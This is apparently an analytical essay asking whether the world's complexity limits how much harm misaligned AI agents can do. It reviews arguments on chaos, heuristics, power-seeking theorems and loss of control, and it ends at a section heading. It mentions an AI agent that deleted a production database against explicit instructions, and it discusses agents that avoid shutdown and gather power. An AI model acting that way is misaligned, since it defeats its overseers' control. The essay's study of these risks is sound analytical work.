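# Does the complexity of the real world protect us from dangerous AI agents?

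## The argument from complexity and the terms it turns on

The argument from complexity holds that the world's complexity and unpredictability keep a misaligned AI, meaning one that acts towards ends its developers and users did not intend, from causing severe harm. Someone who holds this view can accept that future systems will outdo people at programming or mathematics, and that some of them will have bad aims. They can still expect these systems' schemes to fail because events do not go to plan, which is also why clever people's schemes often fail. Barak and Edelman defend a version of this view in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*.

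As a list of premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. Severe harm requires a long plan carried out in the world.
2. A long plan succeeds only if the planner has an accurate model of the world.
3. The world is too complex for an AI to model that accurately.
4. Therefore a misaligned AI cannot cause severe harm.

Most people who hold this view would word it less bluntly, and many would replace "cannot" with "is unlikely to", but the blunt wording makes it clear which premises an opponent has to dispute. An opponent can dispute premise 2 on the ground that simple rules of thumb often do as well as elaborate models, so an agent may do great damage without understanding the world deeply. An opponent can also dispute premise 3 on the ground that an agent can learn the understanding it needs, given enough varied experience. Either reply would be enough to block the conclusion, though they are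 a little awkward to combine, since learning a model hardly matters if an agent doesn't need one. Premise 1 should get more attention than it does, because the difficulty of long plans is irrelevant if a short, crude act can cause severe harm.

The word "that" in premise 3 also matters, because the argument works only if the accuracy a plan needs is the same accuracy that the world's complexity makes impossible. A driver can cross a city without predicting the movements of any particular car, because she can look again at each junction and change her route. So a proof that nobody can predict the world exactly would not establish premise 3 without some reason to think that harmful plans need exact prediction, or at least better prediction than an AI can achieve.

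### What the words mean

Complexity here means many interacting parts, hidden facts and people who react, which together make the results of an action hard to work out. For example, when a council closes a bridge for repairs, drivers find new routes, shops on the old route lose trade, and some parents start driving to school along a road with no crossing. Chaos is a narrower term for the growth of tiny differences in starting conditions until detailed prediction fails. Weather is a familiar example, since a forecast for tomorrow is usually good, while a forecast for a particular day two months away is little better than the seasonal average. People often use the two words interchangeably. Barak and Edelman say in a footnote that they do not mean "chaotic" in the full formal sense, which is a useful caution because a theorem about chaotic systems does not automatically hold for companies or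 elections.

Risk and uncertainty also need separating. Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, follow the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure. A roulette player faces risk, since she knows every pocket on the wheel and the odds of each. Someone planning a picnic faces uncertainty, because she cannot list everything that might happen, let alone attach probabilities to it. The picnic comes from Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, who used it to mark where his own theory stopped applying. (In phrases such as "AI risk" the word just means danger.)

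A heuristic is a simple rule for deciding that ignores part of the available information. A visitor to a strange town uses one when she picks the fuller of two restaurants without reading the menus. Neth and Gigerenzer define heuristics as tools that ignore information in order to reach fast decisions that are accurate and robust under uncertainty. Their definition assumes that simple rules succeed, which is one of the things in dispute, so the plainer definition is safer here. They also argue, based on experiments comparing simple rules with statistical models, that it can be a mistake to meet complexity with equally complicated methods.

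An agent's world model is the knowledge it uses to predict what will follow from an action in a given state. A cook who knows that milk left on a high flame will boil over has a world model, even if she knows nothing about the chemistry of milk. A world model can be rough and partial and still be good enough for the agent's task.

An agent, loosely, is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a traveller who buys a ticket, checks the departure time and gets up early to pack. It is misaligned if its goal is not the one people wanted it to pursue. A builder paid by the day who drags out the job is misaligned with his customer in this sense, even if he is excellent at his trade. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, likewise calls unintended behaviour misaligned only when it comes from a problem with the system's objectives, which excludes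 ordinary crashes and bugs. Misalignment does not by itself mean that people have lost control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that developers might keep a misaligned system in check with enough safety measures. According to the argument above, the world's complexity would be a further check, and developers would not need to build it.

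### How a fielder catches a ball

The standard example of a heuristic replacing a calculation comes from baseball. To reach a ball high in the air, an outfielder could compute where it will land and run there. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, lists what that takes: the ball's initial angle and speed, its mass, the friction of the air and the acceleration due to gravity. Even then, the formula leaves out wind and spin. Solving the equation is the easy part, but the method is hopeless because the outfielder has only a second or so to estimate those quantities by eye.

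The gaze heuristic needs none of them. The fielder fixes her eyes on the ball and runs. If the ball is already high up, she adjusts her speed so that the angle of her gaze stays constant. If it is still climbing, she adjusts her speed so that its image rises at a constant rate. The ball will land behind her if the image's rise speeds up and in front of her if it slows down.

Suppose the fielder is standing exactly where the ball will come down, and ignore air resistance. The ball travels towards her at horizontal speed *v* and returns to eye level after time *T*. At time *t* its height above her eyes is ½*gt*(*T* − *t*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal distance from her is *v*(*T* − *t*). The tangent of her gaze angle is the height divided by the distance. The factor (*T* − *t*) cancels, leaving *gt*/2*v*, which grows at a steady rate. As McLeod and Dienes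 report, Chapman showed in 1968 that the tangent grows at a steady rate, with zero acceleration, only for a fielder standing at the landing place. She can therefore tell from one visible quantity whether she is in the right spot, without knowing *g*, *v* or *T*.

The rule is sturdy because it works by correction. If a gust pushes the ball off course, the gaze angle starts to change and the fielder changes her speed, so she does not have to foresee the gust. Gigerenzer cites experiments in which skilled players behave as the rule predicts. They catch the ball on the run, sometimes after running in a slight arc, and are poor at saying where it will land. He finds the same rule in hawks chasing prey and in the Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile that keeps a constant angle to a source of heat. The missile shows that a machine can kill without calculating its target's path, although people choose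 the target and engineers chose the rule.

Belousov (2016) describes the view of Gigerenzer and the cognitive scientist Henry Brighton that the world is far too complex to model precisely, which they illustrate with the wind and spin acting on a baseball. They therefore accept something very close to premise 3, but they use it to explain why people use simple rules and succeed.

The textbook claim that fielders do without a model is not settled. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) had people chase virtual balls in a headset while the simulated gravity varied by 10 per cent either way. A rule that used only visual angles could not reproduce how the runners' paths changed with gravity, even with extra adjustable parameters. A model that also used gravity and the ball's size, and kept updating its estimate of the landing place, fitted much better. The usable data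 came from only 11 people. Under normal gravity the two accounts predict almost the same paths, which helps explain why earlier experiments had not distinguished them.

The fielder example shows that a simple rule *can* replace a calculation, but not that people manage without any knowledge of how things fall. Her task also suits a simple rule, because it lasts a few seconds, she can see at every moment how she is doing, and one angle gives her nearly all the information she needs. Nobody has found an equivalent of the gaze angle for emptying a bank or bringing down a government, and premise 2 is most plausible for tasks like these.

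### What makes an agent dangerous

Carlsmith gives the most careful description of the kind of agent that people worry about. It has three properties:

- Advanced capability: it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion, or military and business strategy. It need not be better at everything.
- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world.
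- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the real-world environment.

The last two matter most to the argument from complexity because both mention models. An agent with no world model falls outside the definition, so anyone who replies that agents can be harmful without models is describing a different danger from Carlsmith's. That danger may be real, but they cannot simply assume it would unfold the way he describes.

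On the other hand, the system's model of the world can fall far short of perfect foresight. A strategically aware system could answer certain questions about as well as humans can, such as what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. Carlsmith also counts a system as a planner, however it works inside, if it behaves enough like one that others can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. He contrasts planning a trip from New York to San Francisco with pulling a hand off a hot stove, which is closer to a reflex. But he adds that all complex thought consists of many simple if-then steps, so behaviour built out of heuristics may still amount to planning. A thermostat does not count as a planner. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, does plan, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the game.

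Carlsmith concentrates on such agents because they would resist attempts to stop them. Money, access and staying in operation are instrumental goals, meaning they are useful for many different ends, and an agent that plans well enough will tend to recognize this. He observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to avoid being cleaned up. A system that does not seek power can still do a lot of harm, but that harm is easier to limit because the system has only the power it started with and will not fight to keep it.

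### Three sizes of harm

"Severe harm" in premise 1 is too broad. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sorts cases by how many people an event affects, how badly it affects them, and how hard the event is to interrupt. With some adjustment, these categories give three sizes of harm.

The smallest kind is the local incident, which does some damage but is fairly easy to contain. The paper's example is a coding AI that wiped a company's entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing.

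The next category is the large disaster, which causes great damage or suffering but which people can still end, perhaps with great sacrifice. Stix and colleagues adapt its lower boundary from a figure that the US government used in 2011 to mark a national-level event, about $1.4 billion in today's money. *California SB 53* (2025), a state law on large AI developers, sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but these two are similar.

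The largest danger is lasting loss of human control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either extremely costly or impossible. Stix and colleagues reserve their top category for events as final as human extinction, which is stricter than the argument needs, because people could permanently lose control and still be alive. They also use a single estimate of economic cost as a proxy for both an event's severity and its persistence, which hides a difference that matters here. A blackout can cost billions and end within a day, while a slow transfer of authority to machines might cost nothing for years.

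Whether premise 1 holds depends on the scale of the harm. It is false for local incidents, since wiping the database took no long plan. For large disasters, it is an open question that depends on how much damage a few well-placed acts can do before anyone responds. The premise looks strongest for lasting loss of control, because people fight back, and an agent trying to stay in charge has to cope with whatever they try next.

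Even there, the argument from complexity has a gap, because people can lose control without any AI making a long plan or planning to take control at all. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems work against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts both as loss of control. The world's complexity might even speed up passive loss of control, since people have most reason to delegate the decisions they find hardest to follow.

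## The view that complexity protects people

Barak and Edelman published the fullest version of the argument from complexity in 2022. They accept that AI systems will one day far outperform people in many fields, including hacking and software engineering. For the sake of argument, they also accept that somebody will build a system able to carry out a strategy over years. But they doubt that such a system would have much of an advantage over people with AI tools of their own. On their account, people lose control only if the only powerful AIs in several key domains are ones with long-term goals, and they argue against that hypothesis.

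On this view, a goal is long-term if it takes planning on the scale of a world takeover in time, complexity and the number of other agents involved. Winning at chess, designing a bridge and picking shares for next week are short-term goals, while setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term one.

### Where extra intelligence stops paying

Barak and Edelman's main reason is that extra intelligence stops improving predictions beyond a certain distance into the future. The error in predicting an action's consequences grows with that distance, then levels off at the error of a simple baseline, such as the seasonal average for the weather. A sophisticated forecaster beats the baseline by a wide margin at short range, but the margin shrinks to nothing as the range increases. Barak and Edelman see this pattern in weather forecasting and think that macroeconomic forecasting looks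 similar. They also quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer.

Barak and Edelman expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. An AI adviser could recommend selling a product at a loss to raise market share, and people could check that reasoning. A truly superhuman strategy would be more like a chess engine's queen sacrifice, which rests on an enormous tree of moves and replies. An AI chief executive could not explain such a strategy briefly, so the board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman think such trees are far less useful in business than in chess, because too many branches are unpredictable.

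Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train long-range planners from a single distant reward. Suppose a system gets its reward only after *H* steps, and each step has a probability *p* of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is (1 − *p*)^*H*. With *p* at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, could return to an earlier position and try another move, but nobody can return a company to an earlier state. This obstacle is real, but it is much smaller if developers reward shorter pieces of work and then use the system on long tasks, which Barak and Edelman think may happen.

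Their evidence from human affairs comes from Sweden, where the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues matched men's occupations to their scores on army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score (standard deviations above the mean) | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
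| Parliamentarians | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |

Barak and Edelman reason that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent in that ability, about three standard deviations above the mean. Actual leaders are far below that level, although companies pay enough to attract whomever they want.

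The research group AI Impacts offers another explanation for the Swedish scores in *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). If chief executives also need charisma, for example, and few candidates have plenty of both charisma and intelligence, companies will accept a lower test score to get charisma. The scores would then look the same even if intelligence were very useful to a chief executive. The table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm. This is awkward for Barak and Edelman, because a bigger firm has more people to predict and presumably a longer planning horizon. All these averages lie within one standard deviation of each other, so they are weak evidence about a machine far outside the human range.

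AI Impacts accepts part of the argument about horizons. Chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but it doesn't make planning easy, since good heuristics are hard to find. The gap between a superhuman planner and a human one may therefore be smaller than people expect, but not close to zero. A small gap can still matter a good deal, just as a casino profits handsomely from a 2.7 per cent edge at roulette without being able to predict any single spin.

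### How chaos limits foresight

Barak and Edelman draw their error curve as a cartoon. For a chaotic system it is possible to calculate roughly where detailed prediction gives out. Suppose a forecaster measures the starting state with a small error *ε*, and the error grows exponentially at rate *λ*, so that after time *t* it is *εe*^(*λt*). Let *Δ* be the largest error she can tolerate. Setting the two equal and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

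*T* = (1/*λ*) ln(*Δ*/*ε*)

The forecast horizon *T* grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. If a forecaster buys instruments that are a thousand times more precise, *T* increases by just ln(1000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*. If *λ* is 1 per day, that is about one extra week, and another thousandfold improvement adds one more. The formula already assumes that the forecaster has the right equations and solves them perfectly, so greater intelligence can extend her horizon only by helping her measure better.

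How much this matters in practice depends on the Lyapunov time, 1/*λ*, in which an error grows by a factor of about 2.7. AI Impacts puts it at under a second for chaotic activity in neurons. For the slow churning of the Earth's mantle, if that is chaotic at all, it is probably at least 100,000 years, so chaos there doesn't limit any forecast that people care about. AI Impacts suspects that markets are somewhat chaotic, but notes that chaos is hard to prove in systems with so many parts. Without a value of *λ* for a company or an election, the formula can illustrate premise 3, that the world is too complex for an AI to model accurately enough, but cannot establish it.

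It is also possible to predict behaviour in broad terms. Even a perfect copy of a chaotic brain would soon stop matching the original, but most people still predictably go to work on Monday. AI Impacts explains this partly by noting that a chaotic process can have stable statistics, and that some behaviour depends only on those statistics.

### Pinball

AI Impacts compares noughts and crosses, chess and pinball. Most children learn to force a draw at noughts and crosses, so a superior intelligence can't do any better. Chess left plenty of room for improvement, and machines have beaten the best humans since 1997. In pinball, once the ball has bounced a few times, no intelligence can predict where it will go next.

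A short calculation shows how quickly the ball's path becomes unpredictable. If the path is off by a tiny distance *d*, the ball hits a round bumper of radius *R* at a point where the surface's angle differs by at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles that difference, so after the ball travels a distance *L* to the next bumper, it is off by at least 2*Ld*/*R*. With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, that is 5*d*. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows to 2.4 cm in twelve bounces, more than the radius of a bumper. A player who can aim to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely would add only about nine more.

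Yet some people are very good at pinball. They trap the ball on a flipper, let it settle, and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it by a predictable route. This keeps the ball away from the bumpers, where the calculation applies. AI Impacts acknowledges that a machine could beat people in the same way, or by reacting faster. The calculation shows a limit on how far ahead anyone can predict the ball's path among the bumpers, but not on how many points a player can score.

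Observing again also helps, because each new measurement reduces the error and restarts the prediction horizon. This is how the outfielder copes with a gust of wind. AI Impacts makes a similar point about weather control, which would require adjusting the inputs every day as the uncertainties grew. The method works only if the agent can observe and act at intervals that are short compared with 1/*λ*, and can correct its mistakes. A burglar can try another window, but observing again helps much less when a conspirator has one chance at a coup and opponents who are hiding their preparations. The pinball example therefore weakens premise 2, that long plans need an accurate model, more than it weakens premise 3, though it does not refute premise 2 for every kind of plan.

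### Friction

Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that most failed plans fail because of other people. He uses the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term "friction" for the faulty information, broken equipment and human resistance that come between a plan and its result. His main example is Vladimir Putin's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it in secret with a few loyal men, and he depended on informants, collaborators and political unrest inside Ukraine. Nobody around him could contradict him, so everyone from informant to general passed on what the next person wanted to hear.

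Elkus complains that in stories of AI takeover, only the humans meet friction, while everyone the machine needs obeys it. He points out that people already cheat the machines meant to manage them. Uber and Lyft drivers have colluded to set off surge pricing, and much of the traffic websites report is fake. An AI that learned about people from such data would learn partly from fraud. American health authorities, despite enormous resources, could not even get the public to wear masks during the pandemic.

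These are good examples of plans going wrong, but they are less reassuring than Elkus makes them sound. Putin's plan failed, but the war still killed a great many people, so a failed plan can be a catastrophe. Friction also hinders defenders. The health authorities were trying to protect people, and anyone trying to contain a rogue AI system would also need a lot of public cooperation. Putin was misled partly because he was isolated and surrounded by flatterers, and an agent with better sources would have been less badly misled. Elkus says that his objections do not "decisively refute" the scenarios he mocks.

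### Stable worlds and perfect models

Gigerenzer objects to complicated methods. His stable-world principle, set out in *Psychological AI* (2023), is that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data, such as chess. In what he calls a large world, people face uncertainty, often because conditions change unexpectedly. Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu-related visits to doctors from people's searches, had learned that flu is a winter illness, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, it underestimated the visits for months. Gigerenzer expects similar trouble wherever the task is to predict human behaviour.

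Gigerenzer's principle is that complex algorithms "work best" in stable, well-defined situations, which leaves open that they also work elsewhere. In his earlier article on embodied heuristics, he goes further and denies that more complex models generally perform better in dealings with people and other animals. Language models are hard to reconcile with this stronger claim, because they are enormous algorithms that can hold ordinary conversations, which are very far from well-defined games. Even if he is right about complex algorithms, an agent could use a simple one. The principle is a reason to doubt elaborate forecasts of a changing world, but a much weaker reason to doubt that an agent could act effectively in it.

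Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go much further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, arguing that artificial general intelligence, a single system as broadly capable as a person, is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport 2023) lays out their reasoning. Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. That takes a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and they think no such model of a complex system is possible. They write that complex systems are non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the last state or two. Complex systems are also non-ergodic, meaning that averages over time and space lose information that matters, just as the average career is a poor guide to how any one person's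 will go. They argue that approximate models fail too, because their results drift exponentially away from reality.

Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith have not shown the kind of impossibility they invoke. That kind requires a mathematical proof, like the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Landgrebe and Smith survey existing methods that fall short and cite the opinions of Feynman and Heisenberg that no sufficient revolution in mathematics is coming. This evidence does not prove that no future method could work.

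Rapaport's other reply matters more here because it accepts Landgrebe and Smith's mathematics. Even if nobody can build a perfect model of a complex system, people drive cars and hold conversations without one. Every model leaves things out, and an agent that tried to take in everything could not act at all. Landgrebe and Smith insist that for an AI doing complex tasks in natural surroundings "inexact predictions are insufficient", but Rapaport asks whether human predictions are ever exact. A self-driving car is worth having if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers do, even without a mathematical proof of safety. The exponential drift is a problem only for a model that runs without new measurements.

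One of their predictions also looks wrong now, given how well recent chatbots converse. They wrote that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation.

### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the main obstacles are outside the AI system. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies slowly and under human control. They argue that the property that matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. A brilliant person in prison, for example, has very little power.

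In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe many steps between a gain in AI capability and any effect on society. Somebody has to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt, which can be slow. Air traffic control, for instance, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. An AI system cannot remove these limits by improving its own design. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at political forecasting or persuasion.

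The AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that intelligence, like size, can be a vague concept and still be usable in extreme cases. It is unclear whether a long thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the point about the prisoner. The better reply is that the most aggressive users set the speed of adoption. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely bypassing their institutions. If people give AI systems access this readily, a system can gain power because people hand it over.

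Slow adoption is also a poor guide to what a *misaligned* agent could do. A hospital may take years to approve a piece of software, but an agent with a stolen password can act without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor do not base their case for safety on slow adoption. They say their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Their safety argument is mainly that people can keep AI under control without aligning it, and they do not think such control is particularly hard. This claim is about engineering and institutions, and could be true even in a perfectly predictable world.

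As of November 2026, they give complexity no larger role. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still hold that human and organisational change will set the pace. They also see AI progressing rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is close to what Barak and Edelman expected in 2022, when they wrote that the way developers train AI suits goals that people can evaluate and grade.

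Kapoor and colleagues want resilience, the capacity to absorb damage and recover, to become central to managing AI risk, with alignment as one defence among several. They would have little reason to ask for this if they thought the world's complexity already protected people. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor treat complexity as a reason for resilience, because the effects of a new technology emerge from its interactions with people and often surprise everyone.

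### A strong claim and a weak one

The view that complexity protects people can be a strong claim or a weak one. The strong claim is that the world is too complex for any AI to ever understand it well enough to carry out a seriously harmful plan. The weak claim is that complexity reduces the advantage that intelligence brings, so that a system far more intelligent than any human would be only somewhat better at achieving its goals. If the strong claim were true, it would largely settle the question. If only the weak claim were true, we would still need to know how much of an advantage a given harm requires, and some harms may require none.

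Landgrebe and Smith are the only writers here who clearly hold the strong claim. Barak and Edelman hold the weak one. They say that an AI capable of long-term planning may be possible, and deny only that AI would have a "competitive advantage" in it. They also count hacking among the engineering skills at which they expect AI to excel, so their argument gives no reason to think complexity would protect us from the damage a quick attack can do. AI Impacts holds an even weaker version. Elkus writes as if he held the strong claim, but his concession leaves him with the weak one.

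Gigerenzer's position is harder to classify. In *From the Page* (2025), an excerpt from his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World*, he calls superintelligence a fiction and worries more about companies and governments that record everything people do. But his stable-world principle compares methods of prediction and supports at most the weak claim. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise seemed close to making the strong claim in 2025, when they called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But their reasons have always had more to do with institutions than with unpredictability, and their 2026 statement is compatible with the weak claim and does not support the strong one.

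## Two replies: models are unnecessary, or they can be learned

The first reply to the argument from complexity, against premise 2, is that a dangerous agent can do without a good model of the world. The second, against premise 3, is that it can learn one. These replies differ on how complexity affects an agent, and evidence for one can be evidence against the other. People often conflate them because both conclude that an AI can be dangerous.

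### Simple rules may be enough

The reply from simple rules starts from Barak and Edelman's own view that, beyond some horizon, the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple baseline. If so, people with AI tools cannot out-predict a misaligned AI, because the AI can use the same baseline. The contest is then decided by advantages other than forecasting. The AI does not get bored, and it may be faster and run as thousands of copies.

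Many separate attempts can succeed where a long plan would probably fail. A plan of 300 steps, each with a 1 per cent chance of a dead end, succeeds about 5 per cent of the time, because every step has to work. If an agent instead makes 300 separate attempts, each with a 1 per cent chance of success, at least one succeeds about 95 per cent of the time. So a crude agent can manage without a good plan wherever it can keep trying after many failures. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they no longer are once a defender notices the first few and fixes the vulnerability. Defenders with AI tools can also act quickly and in large numbers.

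The rule usually suggested for an agent without foresight is to gain resources, keep its options open and avoid being stopped. Carlsmith's planner works this out by considering what would help it reach its goals, but an agent without foresight could do the same things out of habit.

Keeping options open is useful because the future is hard to predict. A traveller who doesn't know where she will be next month benefits from carrying cash and a flexible ticket. Suppose an agent will later choose among *n* options, whose values it cannot predict now but will see then. If the values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best option is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average. That is 0.5 with one option, 0.67 with two and 0.9 with nine. The agent gets this gain without having to forecast the values. Greater uncertainty also makes the gain larger. If two options have independent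 values that follow the same bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, the better one exceeds the mean by *σ*/√π on average, or about 0.56*σ*. Doubling the uncertainty therefore doubles the benefit of having a second option, whereas the argument from complexity needs uncertainty to reduce that benefit.

An agent can also check at any moment whether the rule is working, by seeing whether it has more money, more access and a running computer. For large schemes, power is therefore the closest equivalent to the fielder's gaze angle, but it is a worse guide because people, unlike a ball, react to what the agent does. They soon notice an agent that takes every resource it can, and then gaining more makes it harder to avoid being stopped. To prevent this, the agent needs some idea of who is watching and what they would object to, which is at least a small world model.

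*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that such broad goals would paralyse an agent. An AI that wanted to eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips would have to list obstacles such as hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, find a strategy against each, and check how the strategies interact. For example, replacing wood with metal prevents termite damage but makes rust a problem. Heylighen argues that no computer could finish this search, even if it used every particle in the universe.

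Heylighen is right about an agent that tries to list every possibility, but an agent can follow a rule without listing anything. A householder can deal with termites when she finds them, without first listing everything that could go wrong with her house. Heylighen explains that animals avoid the same explosion of possibilities by relying on many habits that each guide only some choices, such as spitting out a bitter berry. An agent run by habits could do the same.

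### Power-seeking without a plan

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers an AI of roughly this kind, in which many heuristics compete to control behaviour and particular circumstances trigger each one. The idea comes partly from model-free agents, which learn to choose actions directly, without being given or explicitly taught a world model. Training strengthens whatever earned reward in the past, and the agent need not have an overall goal, whether reward or anything else.

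Some people find this reassuring, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give two reasons not to. First, they argue that a model-free agent may learn to plan anyway, inside its network, because planning is so useful for unfamiliar tasks. This may well be true, but it means giving up the idea that simple rules are enough. Second, they argue that an agent could learn to seek power even without planning. Training keeps useful heuristics, and gaining power is useful for many purposes, so the agent could pick up the habit without working out why it helps. They suggest that some people are like this. Many would plausibly take control of humanity if they could do it securely, and some of them might want to out of learned habit.

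This shows that power-seeking *could* arise without planning, and they claim little more. They concede that such systems may be less drawn to extreme power-seeking than single-minded maximisers, and they list AI that follows heuristics without planning among the research directions that might reduce the risk of takeover. Competing habits can restrain one another. For example, a person on a diet may eat freely when she is hungry but remember her diet when she is less hungry.

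Their argument is also limited because it concerns artificial general intelligence, which they define as superior to humans in virtually all cognitive capacities. Such a system is sophisticated even if it has no plans. Their paper therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that a dangerous agent need not plan than to the claim that it need not understand the world.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

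Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung support the claim that power is useful for so many purposes partly with a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The theorem concerns an agent that moves between the states of a small world, each of which has a reward. Turner and colleagues define a state's power, roughly, as the reward the agent could earn from that state onward by behaving optimally, averaged over the rewards the states might have. They prove that, under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, a state with more options has at least as much power as a state with fewer, and that moving towards more options tends to be optimal.

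As a simple example of the counting, suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, a single state that it never leaves, or stay on and settle in any of *k* other states. Consider every way to assign *k* + 1 different rewards to these states, one to each. A patient agent heads for the state with the highest reward, which is shutdown in only 1/(*k* + 1) of the assignments. With 99 other states, the agent avoids shutdown in 99% of the assignments.

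The original theorem covers only agents that behave optimally, so it does not cover an agent run by habits. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) reports that later work extends the result to wider classes of decision-maker and, under simplifying assumptions, to imperfectly trained agents.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that artificial agents would probably seek power in Turner's sense, meaning a better position to achieve whatever they want. But he denies that the theorem shows they would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

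He first points out that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues do not prove the further conjecture that agents would gather resources at everyone else's expense.

He then replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland has 900 states and the rest of the world has 100, nine deals in ten send the agent to Dreamland. Either this is a real prediction, and engineers have an easy way to make AI safe, or it is absurd, because any sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. If it is absurd, counting states was also a poor way to predict how an agent would treat shutdown.

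Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a particular agent by shuffling its rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street and is appalled at the idea of robbing her. Someone with those two values swapped would rob her, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI's, and neither process assigns values at random.

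The Dreamland objection is good and removes most of the support that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung get from the theorem. It does not affect their other reason, that training keeps whatever habits earn reward. Whether those habits include grabbing access depends on the training tasks, so it has to be tested experimentally. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the counting problem by deriving the loss from human override from assumptions about an agent's persistence, without using a distribution over goals. Its relevance therefore depends on whether real agents fit those assumptions.

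The claim that power-seeking works without foresight is weaker than any claim Thorstad attacks, because it is only about what would happen if an agent habitually sought power, and he disputes whether agents will. The argument from complexity is that even if a misaligned agent exists, the world's complexity would defeat it. If Thorstad is right, people are safer than they feared, but because of the agents' motives rather than the complexity of the world.

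His optimism about motives also rests partly on an exchange with the chatbot GPT-4o. He told it to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no, for sensible moral reasons, but a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what an agent would do halfway through a long task.

### Harm through selection

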